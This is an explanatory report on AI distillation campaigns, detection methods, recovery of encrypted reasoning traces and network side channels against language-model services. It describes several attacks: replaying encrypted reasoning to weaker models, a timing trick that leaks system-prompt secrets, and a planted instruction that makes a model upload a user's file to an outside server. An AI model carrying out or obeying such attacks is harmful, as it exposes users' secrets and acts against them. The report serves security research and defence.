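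Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had told US senators about a later and larger campaign by Alibaba's Qwen laboratory. It involved about 28.8 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts between April 22 and June 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026). Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges, or 26 a day, which a busy programmer could easily exceed.

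On September 30, OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot of a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI first saw the activity in early July, according to its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link to Moonshot.

### Do the dates in the US advisory work?

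The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation on September 8, 2026, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said that the Chinese government was probably aware. They also said that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

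In their section on attribution, the agencies list companies, models and skills, and cite the scale and sophistication of the campaigns as evidence. They include little of the account-level evidence that Anthropic described, so the details that outsiders can check matter more. One is the claim that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3.

DeepSeek released the first V3 on December 26, 2024, and the first R1 on January 20, 2025. Most of the listed models came out later.

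| Listed model | Release | Next DeepSeek release under the V3 or R1 name |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | March 2023 and May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 22, 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 | Early August 2025 | V3.1, August 21, 2025 |
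| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp, the same day; V3.2, December 2025 |

The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which are not the names of any OpenAI models. The agencies may have meant GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025.

The claim can be true if "R1 and V3" includes the later versions, because DeepSeek kept those names for most of 2025. Even then, the agencies' time window is wrong for GPT-5, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which nobody outside their makers was using in mid-2025. For the original V3 and R1, which made DeepSeek famous, the only clear candidates on the list are GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

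The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the technical report on the original V3, which was released before Claude 3.7, so the missing cost can't include data from Claude 3.7 or later models. It does understate what V3 cost to develop, but DeepSeek said in the report that the figure covered only the final training and excluded earlier research and experiments.

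The MiniMax claim has a similar problem. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro, among other models, to improve its M2 model, but M2 came out in October 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim can be true only of a successor such as M2.1. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI releases under a permissive licence. It also counts one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and by its nickname, Nano Banana. Whoever compiled the lists was careless about versions, so the lists are not a reliable guide to which model trained which, but none of this shows that the campaigns didn't happen.

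### The replies

eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports on the advisory, which China's Commerce Ministry rejected the next day. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in September 2025, when *Nature* published its R1 paper. Its researchers told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the underlying base model had read web pages containing text from such models.

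In July, a White House adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. The company's best-known defence came from an employee, Randy Xian. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes his sarcastic reply that Fable 5 had gone public on July 1 and K3 had launched on July 15, so Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days.

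Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but long enough for a late round of fine-tuning. If Moonshot had no earlier access, the short window limits how much of K3 could depend on Fable 5. The agencies repeated the accusation in September. They said Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data, but did not say how much or when.

### How much of Chinese progress does distillation explain?

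Several researchers told Shen's newspaper or wrote online that the case against K3 lacked evidence, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Others objected to the word "theft", because nobody holds copyright in a model's output. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commentators who found the complaint hypocritical, given Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books. This objection is about fairness and has no bearing on how much distillation helps.

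CNAS argues that distillation helps a great deal, because the companies doing it are competent, compete in a cutthroat market, and would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if it weren't helping them. It also quotes Wang Xiang of Fudan University as saying that Chinese AI companies must end their "reliance on shortcuts". This is decent evidence that the companies find distillation worthwhile. It doesn't show that they would be far behind without it, because a company would also pay for data that saved it a few months.

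CNAS's argument from volume is weaker. CNAS compares the tokens taken from Claude with the data used to fine-tune R1, which the research group Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, and says that even a third of the Claude total would be larger "by orders of magnitude". A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, which is only 8 to 21 times as much. Using a third also assumes an equal split, but DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At Lambert's rate, DeepSeek's share comes to less than 4 billion tokens, which is smaller than the R1 fine-tuning dataset.

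The number of exchanges may be a poor guide to how much a rival gains. *s1* got a large improvement from 1,000 examples, so 150,000 well-chosen exchanges could matter a lot. But the original V3 was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and no reported campaign could supply enough data to train a base model on that scale.

A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS explains why outsiders can't do this at full size. They would need a Chinese company's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, which are scattered over several American hosts. The training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and coding than in abstract puzzles. This could be because science and coding skills are easier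 to distil, or because the companies worked harder on the skills customers pay for.

The published evidence indicates that distillation is cheap and effective for particular skills and that several Chinese laboratories have probably used it heavily, but nobody has shown that it is the core of their development. Successfully blocking distillation may provide better evidence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models' abilities might not hold up as detection improves, according to Axios. If he is right, laboratories that lose access should fall behind, though US restrictions on AI chips would make it hard to tell what caused the decline.

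### Detecting a campaign in the traffic

A provider's main difficulty is that each prompt looks innocent. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test batches of 1,500 prompts instead of judging them one by one. A small language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents its meaning. The detector then compares the batch with past honest traffic using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy:

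MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within honest traffic) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

Suppose honest prompts have an average similarity of 0.5 to each other. Two honest batches then score 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. Prompts in a repetitive batch might have an average similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.45 to honest prompts, which gives a score of 0.8 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.4. Liu and colleagues compared many pairs of honest batches and set the alarm level at the score that 95% of the pairs fell below, so the method needs no examples of attacks.

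They tried it on 14 pairings of attack prompts with normal ones, and mixed the two in different proportions.

| Attack prompts in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The most sensitive of six other methods caught 70.5% of attack batches at the 5% level, but also flagged 14.2% of honest ones. Attackers who chose their prompts to evade the new detector had modest success, lowering its detection rate at the 5% level from 84% to 70% in a test on classifying film reviews. The evasion also reduced the student model's accuracy from 76% to 67%, on a task where guessing gets about half right.

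The results probably overstate how well the method works. Many of the attack prompts came from Wikipedia text or reading-comprehension questions, and much of the normal traffic came from single-purpose collections such as film reviews or news stories. A real distiller who wants coding skills sends coding tasks, as many paying customers do.

The detector also does poorly on small batches. With batches of 100 prompts, it caught only 1.2% of those at the 5% level. In the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the average account sent about 1,150 prompts, so most accounts might never fill one batch of 1,500. The provider would first have to work out which accounts belong together so it could pool their prompts. Anthropic says it has tools for this, and it noticed shared payment methods and synchronised timing among DeepSeek's accounts.

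The detector also needs a clean record of honest traffic. When Liu and colleagues included 5% attack prompts in that record, the detector flagged 62.7% of honest batches and almost none of the batches containing 5% attack prompts. If distillers have been active since 2024, a provider can't assume that last year's traffic was honest.

Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. A provider that receives 100 million prompts a day would fill about 67,000 batches, and a 0.3% false alarm rate would flag about 200 of them, covering 300,000 prompts. If staff review the flagged batches, strangers read honest customers' messages. If the provider blocks accounts automatically, some customers lose a service their business may depend on.

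Some legitimate work closely resembles distillation. According to Semafor, OpenAI's letter to Congress lists warning signs such as users scoring the model's responses, trying to extract its reasoning, or generating large amounts of synthetic data. But companies testing their own chatbots often have a stronger model score the replies, and academics routinely generate synthetic data.

### Checks, altered answers and shared warnings

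Identity checks are meant to stop distillers before they send any queries. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says were the categories most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. The extra checks burden students and small companies, who have the least time for them.

Distillers can get around these checks by using resellers, which the US agencies call "transfer stations". These businesses buy or create accounts in bulk and pass customers' requests through them. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation mixed in among unrelated requests. CNAS found that one large reseller, CloseAI, lists the cost of banned accounts among its operating expenses. Cloud platforms leave another gap, because customers can use Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon promises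 not to show their prompts to the model's developer. Honest businesses want that promise, so closing the gap would give them somewhat less privacy.

The agencies also recommend that providers "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers to make the stolen data less useful. This seems the worst option for honest users, who would know if their account were blocked and could appeal, but may build on slightly worse answers without ever finding out. The agencies say distillers already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so the intended targets may notice the change before an innocent customer does.

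Antidistillation methods alter every answer in ways meant to hurt only a student model trained on the answers. Savani and colleagues (2025) proposed one in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider keeps a small stand-in student and estimates how learning from each possible next token would affect it. The provider's own model, the teacher, then favors tokens that would teach the stand-in badly, while staying close to what it would have written anyway. In their tests, students learned much less from the altered reasoning at a similar level of teacher accuracy. A stronger setting protects more but makes the teacher less accurate, and every customer gets the altered text. The method also depends on a rival's student learning much as the stand-in does.

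Providers can share what they find, which matters because a distiller who spreads requests over OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon shows each of them only a fragment. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators to other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, short codes computed from suspicious prompts or account details, so that companies could find matches without revealing the prompts. It also says that uncertainty over competition and privacy law slows such sharing. One company's mistake could get a customer banned everywhere, so companies that share a list would need a common appeals process.

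Sharing would also help when copying shifts from one developer's models to another's. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had trained newer models on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards.

A distiller can avoid most of these defences in two ways. The first is to buy conversations that other people have already had with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this much harder to stop than direct querying. The accounts involved may belong to real customers with ordinary questions. The second is to distil a rival's model that was itself distilled from the original. CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's skills, others can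 freely learn from that developer's model, and the American provider sees none of that traffic.

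## How did encrypted reasoning become readable?

A distiller gains more from a model's reasoning trace than from its final answer, because the trace also includes the approaches the model tried and abandoned. In its 2026 issue brief on adversarial distillation, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, names reasoning extraction as one of the most urgent distillation methods. Savani and colleagues had warned in 2025 that a company returning long traces gives up valuable intellectual property and helps competitors copy its model cheaply.

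Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stopped returning full reasoning traces as plain text but kept sending them to API customers in encrypted form. In 2026, researchers found that customers could recover the text without breaking the encryption.

### Why customers hold text they can't read

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a failing test. The model reasons about the likely cause and outputs a command to open a file. The assistant's software, which runs on the programmer's computer, opens the file and sends its contents to the provider in a new request. The server that receives this request may have no record of the first one, so the software has to resend the whole conversation. If it leaves out the reasoning, the model has to work out the cause again.

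The provider encrypts the reasoning trace with its own key and sends it to the customer's software, which returns it, still encrypted, with the next request. This avoids the cost of storing traces on the provider's servers, and it works for customers who choose a mode in which the provider retains nothing.

As of July 2026, no provider had published the details of its encryption. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, inferred the general design from tests. In simplified form, a block contains

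*c* = Enc(*K*, trace) and *t* = MAC(*K*, header, *c*),

where *K* is the provider's secret key, *c* is the encrypted trace and the header holds details such as the version. The tag *t* is a message authentication code, a short checksum that nobody can compute without *K*. If a customer changes a single character of *c*, the tag no longer matches and the API rejects the block.

The tag proves that the provider made the block and that nobody has altered it, but not that the block belongs to the conversation where it appears, because nothing in the formula identifies a conversation or a customer. The providers also appeared to use the same key for everyone, so a block copied from one account to another would pass the check.

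This looseness let customers switch to a cheaper model halfway through a conversation without losing the earlier reasoning, and let providers reroute requests between models.

The model needs the trace in plain text to continue from it, so the provider decrypts the encrypted block before the model runs. After that, the trace's main protection is the model's training to refuse requests for it.

### Green's report in May

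The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these blocks while setting up an AI agent, when Claude's API returned an error about a signature on a "thinking" block. Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes a weekend of experiments on the APIs of OpenAI and Anthropic. Both APIs always returned an error when a block had been altered, but they accepted intact old blocks in new sessions, including sessions on a different account. OpenAI also accepted blocks across models, while the Claude models were more restrictive.

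An API might accept a block without the model using it, so Green also tested whether replayed blocks affected the model's replies. In one test, a model reasoned about a social security number. Green replayed the block into a session on another account, and the same number appeared in the reply. Most replays had no visible effect, though. When Green had told the first model to withhold the information from the user, the model in later sessions mostly withheld it too.

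Green also found a way to extract secrets without replaying or decrypting the reasoning. For example, a company's chatbot might have a secret in its standing instructions and orders never to reveal it. An attacker asks the model to do a short calculation if the first bit of the secret is 0 and a very long one if it is 1, and to give the same visible reply either way. The model can comply without stating the secret, but the long calculation produces more reasoning, which makes the encrypted block bigger, raises the token count and delays the reply. An attacker with only a chat window could work out the bit from the delay alone.

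Green tried this on an eight-bit secret, with ten trials per bit, and the short and long cases gave clearly different signals. At that rate, extracting a 20-character password stored as 160 bits would take 1,600 requests, which is slow but affordable. Green also tried and failed to extract the providers' own system prompts, and concluded that the models have none when customers reach them through the API, although they readily produce made-up ones.

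OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the reported behavior, and Green's scripts reached the company too late to help. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in replays or side channels, but that it might change its documentation to warn developers. Green thought this was mostly reasonable. Nobody had yet shown how to steal anything important with a replayed block. Still, Green advised both companies to stop blocks from working in other sessions or accounts without waiting for a serious attack.

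### The weaker sibling

In an update dated August 11, Green credited a working attack to a group of European researchers who had taken up the idea from the post.

Panfilov and colleagues made encrypted reasoning readable by adding a second model. Providers train their best models heavily to refuse requests for their reasoning, but their smaller, cheaper models often have weaker defences. The researchers took a block of encrypted reasoning produced by a strong model, replayed it to a weaker model from the same company, and got the weaker model to write out the contents. This avoided the strong model's refusals because the researchers never asked it to reveal its reasoning.

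In July 2026, this worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every Gemini model tested could use blocks from every other, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could use blocks from every earlier generation tested. Anthropic's Fable 5 was an exception, since no other Claude model tested could use its blocks. Providers could evidently restrict which models used a block.

To test whether the recovered text was genuine, Panfilov and colleagues gave each model 120 programming problems and compared the length of each recovered trace with the number of reasoning tokens billed. The median ratio was 1.00 for all three companies, and between 82% and 89% of traces came within 5% of the billed length. The recovered text was about five times as long as the summary customers normally see. Matching lengths don't prove that the wording is the same, and the researchers acknowledge that they had no original traces to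 compare with. However, small copying errors would hardly matter for training a student model.

### Secrets in public logs

Encrypted blocks worked across accounts, so the reasoning from other people's sessions was also readable. Programmers often publish logs of their sessions with AI agents, and the encrypted blocks stay in the files. Panfilov and colleagues collected 6,708 public logs and decoded 315,320 blocks from them. They found 367 items of personal information and 182 credentials, which together come to about one item for every 12 logs. Of these, 62 API keys, 33 passwords and 30 personal email addresses came from sessions by genuine users.

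Even if a programmer removed every password from the readable part of a log before publishing it, the same passwords could remain in the encrypted part, where the programmer couldn't see or delete them. In some cases, the personal information came from the model's memory rather than the user's input.

A caption in the researchers' online summary gives 704 items from genuine user sessions alone, but the paper's total is 549, and the summary doesn't explain the difference. According to the summary, 64 of the 704 appeared nowhere in the visible part of the logs, so the other 640 were presumably readable without any attack. Decoding therefore exposed far fewer new secrets than the headline numbers suggest, although 64 is still a lot for people who thought they had published nothing private.

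Panfilov and colleagues found two further problems. A model sometimes works through dangerous information in its reasoning before giving a safe answer, and decoding the block recovers the dangerous part. An attacker can also plant an instruction in a block and leave it in a shared session. When someone resumes that session, the model treats the instruction as its own earlier reasoning. In a demonstration, a user asked for a script to edit a presentation. The model wrote one that also uploaded the file to an outside server, and nothing in the visible conversation explained the upload.

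Public logs also appealed to distillers because somebody else had already paid for the expensive reasoning, and decoding 10,000 traces with a small model cost very little. The provider would see no suspicious traffic to its best model, so it could not detect the distillers by checking for repetitive prompts there.

### The July campaign

The reasoning-extraction campaign that OpenAI reported on September 30 used a similar method. The operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and had a model transcribe it in another. According to Johnson, the company counted 16,000 requests from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25 that fitted the same extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation.

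The requests averaged four per user over the two days, which would make any single account hard to pick out. If half the requests produced a usable trace, the operators would have obtained 8,000 traces, eight times the number of examples that gave an open model a large improvement in the *s1* experiment. The one-half figure is a guess, since OpenAI hasn't said how many traces they obtained.

Part of the method that OpenAI called "novel" was already known. Green had reported the underlying weakness, replay across sessions and accounts, to OpenAI before the campaign began, and then described it in a post at the end of May. The operators may have learned it from that post or found it themselves.

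OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on Moonshot AI's behalf and said it didn't know whether all of the activity was related. This attribution is narrower than the headlines implied. OpenAI told Johnson it was withholding further information for security reasons.

There are some reasons to believe it. OpenAI can see account details, payments and network addresses that outsiders can't. Anthropic had separately reported in February that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, so the July campaign would fit a pattern. Panfilov and colleagues offer a hint from outside the two companies. When they started Moonshot's Kimi K3 off with the opening words of a decoded Claude trace, both its reasoning and its answer shifted towards Claude's style. Other models, such as Inkling, showed no comparable effect.

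Moonshot's involvement seems plausible but unproven. The Kimi experiment concerns Claude, so at most it suggests that Moonshot trained on Claude's reasoning at some point, and Claude's writing could have reached the training data through public logs. Anthropic and OpenAI both compete with Moonshot. According to eSecurity Planet, China's commerce ministry said the wider American accusations lacked factual and legal grounds, and it defended distillation as a neutral, widely used technique. The ministry replied before OpenAI made its accusation, so it didn't address OpenAI's evidence, which nobody outside the company can check.

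Moonshot had already launched K3 when the campaign's activity peaked, so most of the extracted reasoning would have been useful only for a later model.

### What the providers fixed

All three companies acknowledged Panfilov and colleagues' report, and the attacks in the paper no longer work. The main repair was to include details of the session in the calculation of the tag:

*t* = MAC(*K*, header, *c*, conversation, model).

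A block moved to another conversation or another model now fails the check. The fix can't undo earlier decoding, so the researchers advise treating secrets in published logs as compromised. They also advise removing reasoning blocks before sharing a log, because users can't redact them.

The security company Xint found that, after the August repairs, OpenAI's feature for compressing long conversations could still expose hidden reasoning (Mascellino, 2026, *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers*). OpenAI fixed the flaw on October 23 and paid Xint $6,000.

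On November 20, OpenAI described a broader set of defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) summarises the main ones. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API now discards the reasoning that followed it. Classifiers also check the text that a model sends to outside tools for hidden reasoning. On OpenAI's internal benchmark, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

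*OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that those figures are averages over OpenAI's own tests and that GPT-6 Astra came out in September. The model that failed more than half the time was released after the August repairs, which suggests that stopping replay between conversations had solved only part of the problem.

A fall from 54.0% to 0.2% makes extraction 270 times harder by this measure. To collect 1,000 traces, a distiller once needed fewer than 2,000 attempts and would now need about 500,000, which would be much easier to notice. But the benchmark can cover only attacks that OpenAI thought to include, and the company's August repairs had missed the compression flaw. A new attack could succeed much more often until somebody reports it.

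### Making traces from answers

A rival may not need the real traces. Research on trace inversion, published in March 2026, showed how to synthesise useful reasoning traces from a model's answers alone. These traces may differ from the model's actual reasoning, but another model can still learn from them.

None of the repairs above affects this method, because the distiller never handles an encrypted block or asks a model to reveal its reasoning. For the same reason, the attempt wouldn't count as an extraction in OpenAI's benchmark. The attempt looks to the provider like any other collection of answers.

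In OpenAI's experiments on coding and defensive security tasks, according to O'Shei, student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries. But a distiller who can't get exact traces can use synthetic ones, which are better than summaries, so the more relevant comparison is between exact and synthetic traces. Hiding the exact traces gives a provider little protection against copying unless they are much better than synthetic ones, in which case it still delays copying somewhat.

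Hiding reasoning traces is better justified when they contain information the answer leaves out, such as a stranger's password or steps in a dangerous procedure. No one can reliably reconstruct that information from the answer alone.

### What users lose

O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to read them. When an agent works unsupervised, mistakes often show up first in its reasoning, and someone who can see it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes files or does something else destructive. O'Shei accepts that the written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what the model is doing, but it can still be a useful warning.

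The providers' summaries only partly address this objection. A summary a fifth as long as the full text might leave out the one sentence that would have worried the customer, and the customer couldn't tell it was missing. Providers can still monitor the full text, but they don't know what each customer has authorised an agent to do.

Panfilov and colleagues raise a privacy objection that seems harder to answer. Hiding reasoning protects the provider's business, but the users whose logs leaked bore much of the risk, and they couldn't have checked what the blocks contained. The researchers also note that most safety research on commercial models now happens without access to the models' reasoning, and they leave open whether providers should encrypt it at all. A provider could reduce the privacy problem without publishing full traces, for instance by telling customers when a block contains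 a password or personal details and letting them delete that block.

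## What do packet sizes and response times reveal?

The sizes of encrypted packets and the timing of replies mostly reveal users' data, such as the topic of a conversation. They rarely reveal facts about the model, and none of the attacks below recovers its weights.

### Why encrypted text keeps its length

Websites and apps encrypt their traffic with a protocol called Transport Layer Security (TLS). The ciphers it commonly uses combine each byte of text with one byte of random-looking data, so

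size of encrypted message = size of original message + *C*,

where *C* is a small constant. Green used the same property to read a secret from the size of encrypted reasoning blocks.

When a provider streams a reply of 300 tokens, an eavesdropper can see 300 packet sizes and 299 time gaps between packets. If the provider sent the reply in one piece, the eavesdropper would learn little more than its total length.

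Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* shows real packets from a streamed answer about Portugal. The packet for the token "Port" was 95 bytes and the one for "ug" was 93. The tokens have four and two characters, so the other 91 bytes in each packet are overhead. The table continues the answer with invented packets that have the same overhead.

| Packet size in bytes | Size minus 91 | Hidden token |
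|---|---|---|
| 95 | 4 | "Port" |
| 93 | 2 | "ug" |
| 93 | 2 | "al" |
| 94 | 3 | " is" |
| 93 | 2 | " a" |
| 99 | 8 | " country" |
| 92 | 1 | "." |

The eavesdropper sees only the first column, but can learn the overhead by opening an account and looking at their own traffic. A length of 1 almost always means punctuation, because even the word "a" normally has a space before it.

Some services used to resend the whole reply so far with every new token, so each packet was longer than the last by the length of the new token. For example, if the first four packets were 95, 97, 99 and 102 bytes long, the second, third and fourth tokens were 2, 2 and 3 bytes long.

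### The token-length attack of 2024

Many different sentences can fit the same lengths. A sentence missing one four-letter noun and one five-letter noun can be completed in nearly 800,000 ways. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the possibilities by training two language models to translate lengths into text. One guessed the first sentence of a reply, and the other guessed each later sentence, using the previous guess as context. Both were trained on GPT-4's replies, which often open with stock phrases.

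In its best-known results, the attack accurately reconstructed the opening sentence of 27% of replies and found that sentence's topic in 53%. For whole replies, those figures fall to 9% and 38%, and the attack reconstructed only about 1% exactly.

The test for finding the topic was also generous, accepting any guessed sentence whose similarity in meaning to the real one scored above 0.5. In one accepted guess, a sentence about alcohol harming liver function became one about alcohol harming sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol but would be wrong about the harm.

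The success rate on opening sentences fell to 28% for topics unlike those in the training data. On live traffic, the rate ranged from 53% for OpenAI's custom chatbots to 18% for its API, which sent tokens in pairs. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied immensely with other prompts and models. It also pointed out that the attacker cannot check a guess.

Weiss and colleagues warned the affected companies in February 2024, and most patched their systems within a month. Perplexity, Writesonic, CKSource and Anthropic did not answer messages sent over six weeks. Cloudflare's fix adds a field of random length to every streamed message, so packet size no longer reveals token length. Users' software ignores the extra field.

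### Whisper Leak

An eavesdropper may be able to identify the topic of a question without reconstructing any words. For *Whisper Leak*, two Microsoft researchers prepared 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the packet sizes and timings, and tested them on unseen versions of the question.

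The study's main score combines precision and recall across all possible thresholds for flagging a conversation. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The paper's text gives this figure as above 98%, but only 13 models reach that level in its results. Google's Gemini models scored 82% to 84% and Amazon's Nova models 71% to 78%. Guessing would score about 50%.

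Packet sizes were usually enough without the timings. Sizes alone gave a score of 98.6% for GPT-4o mini even though OpenAI had patched its systems after the 2024 attack, so the patch evidently didn't protect the traffic Microsoft tested.

The experiment covers one narrow topic. Many of the 100 questions are close paraphrases, such as "Is money laundering illegal?" and "Isn't money laundering illegal?", which a model will tend to answer similarly. Real conversations about money laundering vary far more. The researchers also didn't test whether the method can find people discussing political dissent, though Microsoft's announcement of *Whisper Leak* reasonably warns that governments could use it for this.

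### Why 99% accuracy can mean 1% correct

Nearly half of the conversations in Microsoft's data were about money laundering, but on a real network the share would be tiny. Suppose an internet provider watches a million conversations, and 100 of them are about it.

| Detector | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99% of the topic, wrongly flags 1% of the rest | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
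| Catches 99% of the topic, wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Catches 20% of the topic, wrongly flags nothing | 20 | 0 | 100% |

The first detector classifies 99% of conversations correctly, but 99 of every 100 people it flags never mentioned the topic. An attacker who wants few false alarms therefore has to set a high threshold for flagging and miss most of the targets.

*Whisper Leak* projects its results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about the target topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% when the classifier caught between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. When it caught half of them, precision stayed at 100% for eight models, fell to 10.5% for four and fell below 4% for the other five.

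The fall from 100% to 10.5% appears to come from a single false alarm. The published figures are consistent with a test set containing a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,340. One false alarm among those is equivalent to 4.27 in 10,000, which gives a precision of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27), or 10.5%. A projection of 100% would then mean that the test produced no false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000 would pass that test about one time in ten, yet on a real network it would raise ten false alarms for every target conversation.

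The researchers warn that these precision figures are projections. They add that a real attacker could do better by collecting more training data or watching the same person over many conversations. This seems right, since someone whose conversations trigger the alarm five times in a week is a much better suspect than someone who triggers it once.

Microsoft began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft itself in October. Other providers declined to act or never replied, and the paper doesn't name them. OpenAI's fix, much like Cloudflare's, adds random text to each streamed message, and Microsoft and Mistral adopted similar fixes.

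On a GPT-4o mini model hosted by Microsoft, the fix lowered the classifier's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, but Microsoft says the remaining risk is no longer practical. Both can be true because a classifier can score this high and still raise mostly false alarms. In the main test, it scored between 89% and 94% on several unprotected models, but when it had to catch a tenth of the target conversations, at most 2.3% of the conversations it flagged were projected to be real targets.

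### Speculative decoding

Some providers speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. It accepts the guesses up to the first wrong one, and the server sends the accepted tokens out together. (Some versions get their guesses from stored text or from the large model itself.)

Most guesses are right in a stock phrase, so four tokens might go out in one packet, while an unusual drug name might go out one token at a time. The packet sizes therefore show which parts of the reply were easy to predict, and the pattern is similar each time someone asks the same question.

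Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, 2024) tested this on 50 medical questions. They recorded each question up to 30 times, trained a classifier on the patterns, and had it identify the question in new recordings. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. With the model's temperature at 0.3, which makes its replies fairly repeatable, the classifier was right 92% to 100% of the time on three research systems. On a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles away, it was right 77.6% of the time. At a temperature of 1.0, that fell to 24%.

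The attacker in those tests already knew the exact list of questions. When the researchers reworded the questions, accuracy fell to 40% on one research system and to about 20% on the other two. They didn't attack any commercial service.

Hiding the length of each token doesn't stop this attack, because the packet still grows with the number of tokens in it. Timing can also reveal the pattern, since accepted guesses arrive in a burst. *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) used timing alone to tell two queries apart with nearly 100% success. Picking one question out of 50 is much harder. Wei and colleagues' timing attack of this kind on their vLLM server was right 14.4% of the time, and 6.4% under simulated heavy load.

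Speculative decoding can also expose stored data to an ordinary user. One system that Wei and colleagues tested takes its guesses from a collection of 120,000 past conversations. If several tokens arrive together, that sequence must be in the collection. The researchers recovered about 200,000 sequences in three hours by asking the model to continue phrases they had already found. A provider can prevent this by using only public text for the guesses.

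### Shared prompt caches

Prompt caches let one customer learn about another's prompts without watching network traffic. A reply starts sooner if someone has recently sent a prompt with the same opening, as with vLLM's shared key-value cache.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used one account to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters and another to send a prompt with the same first 95%. They then compared the second prompt's delay with the delay for completely new prompts. Repeating this 250 times let them distinguish caching from network noise.

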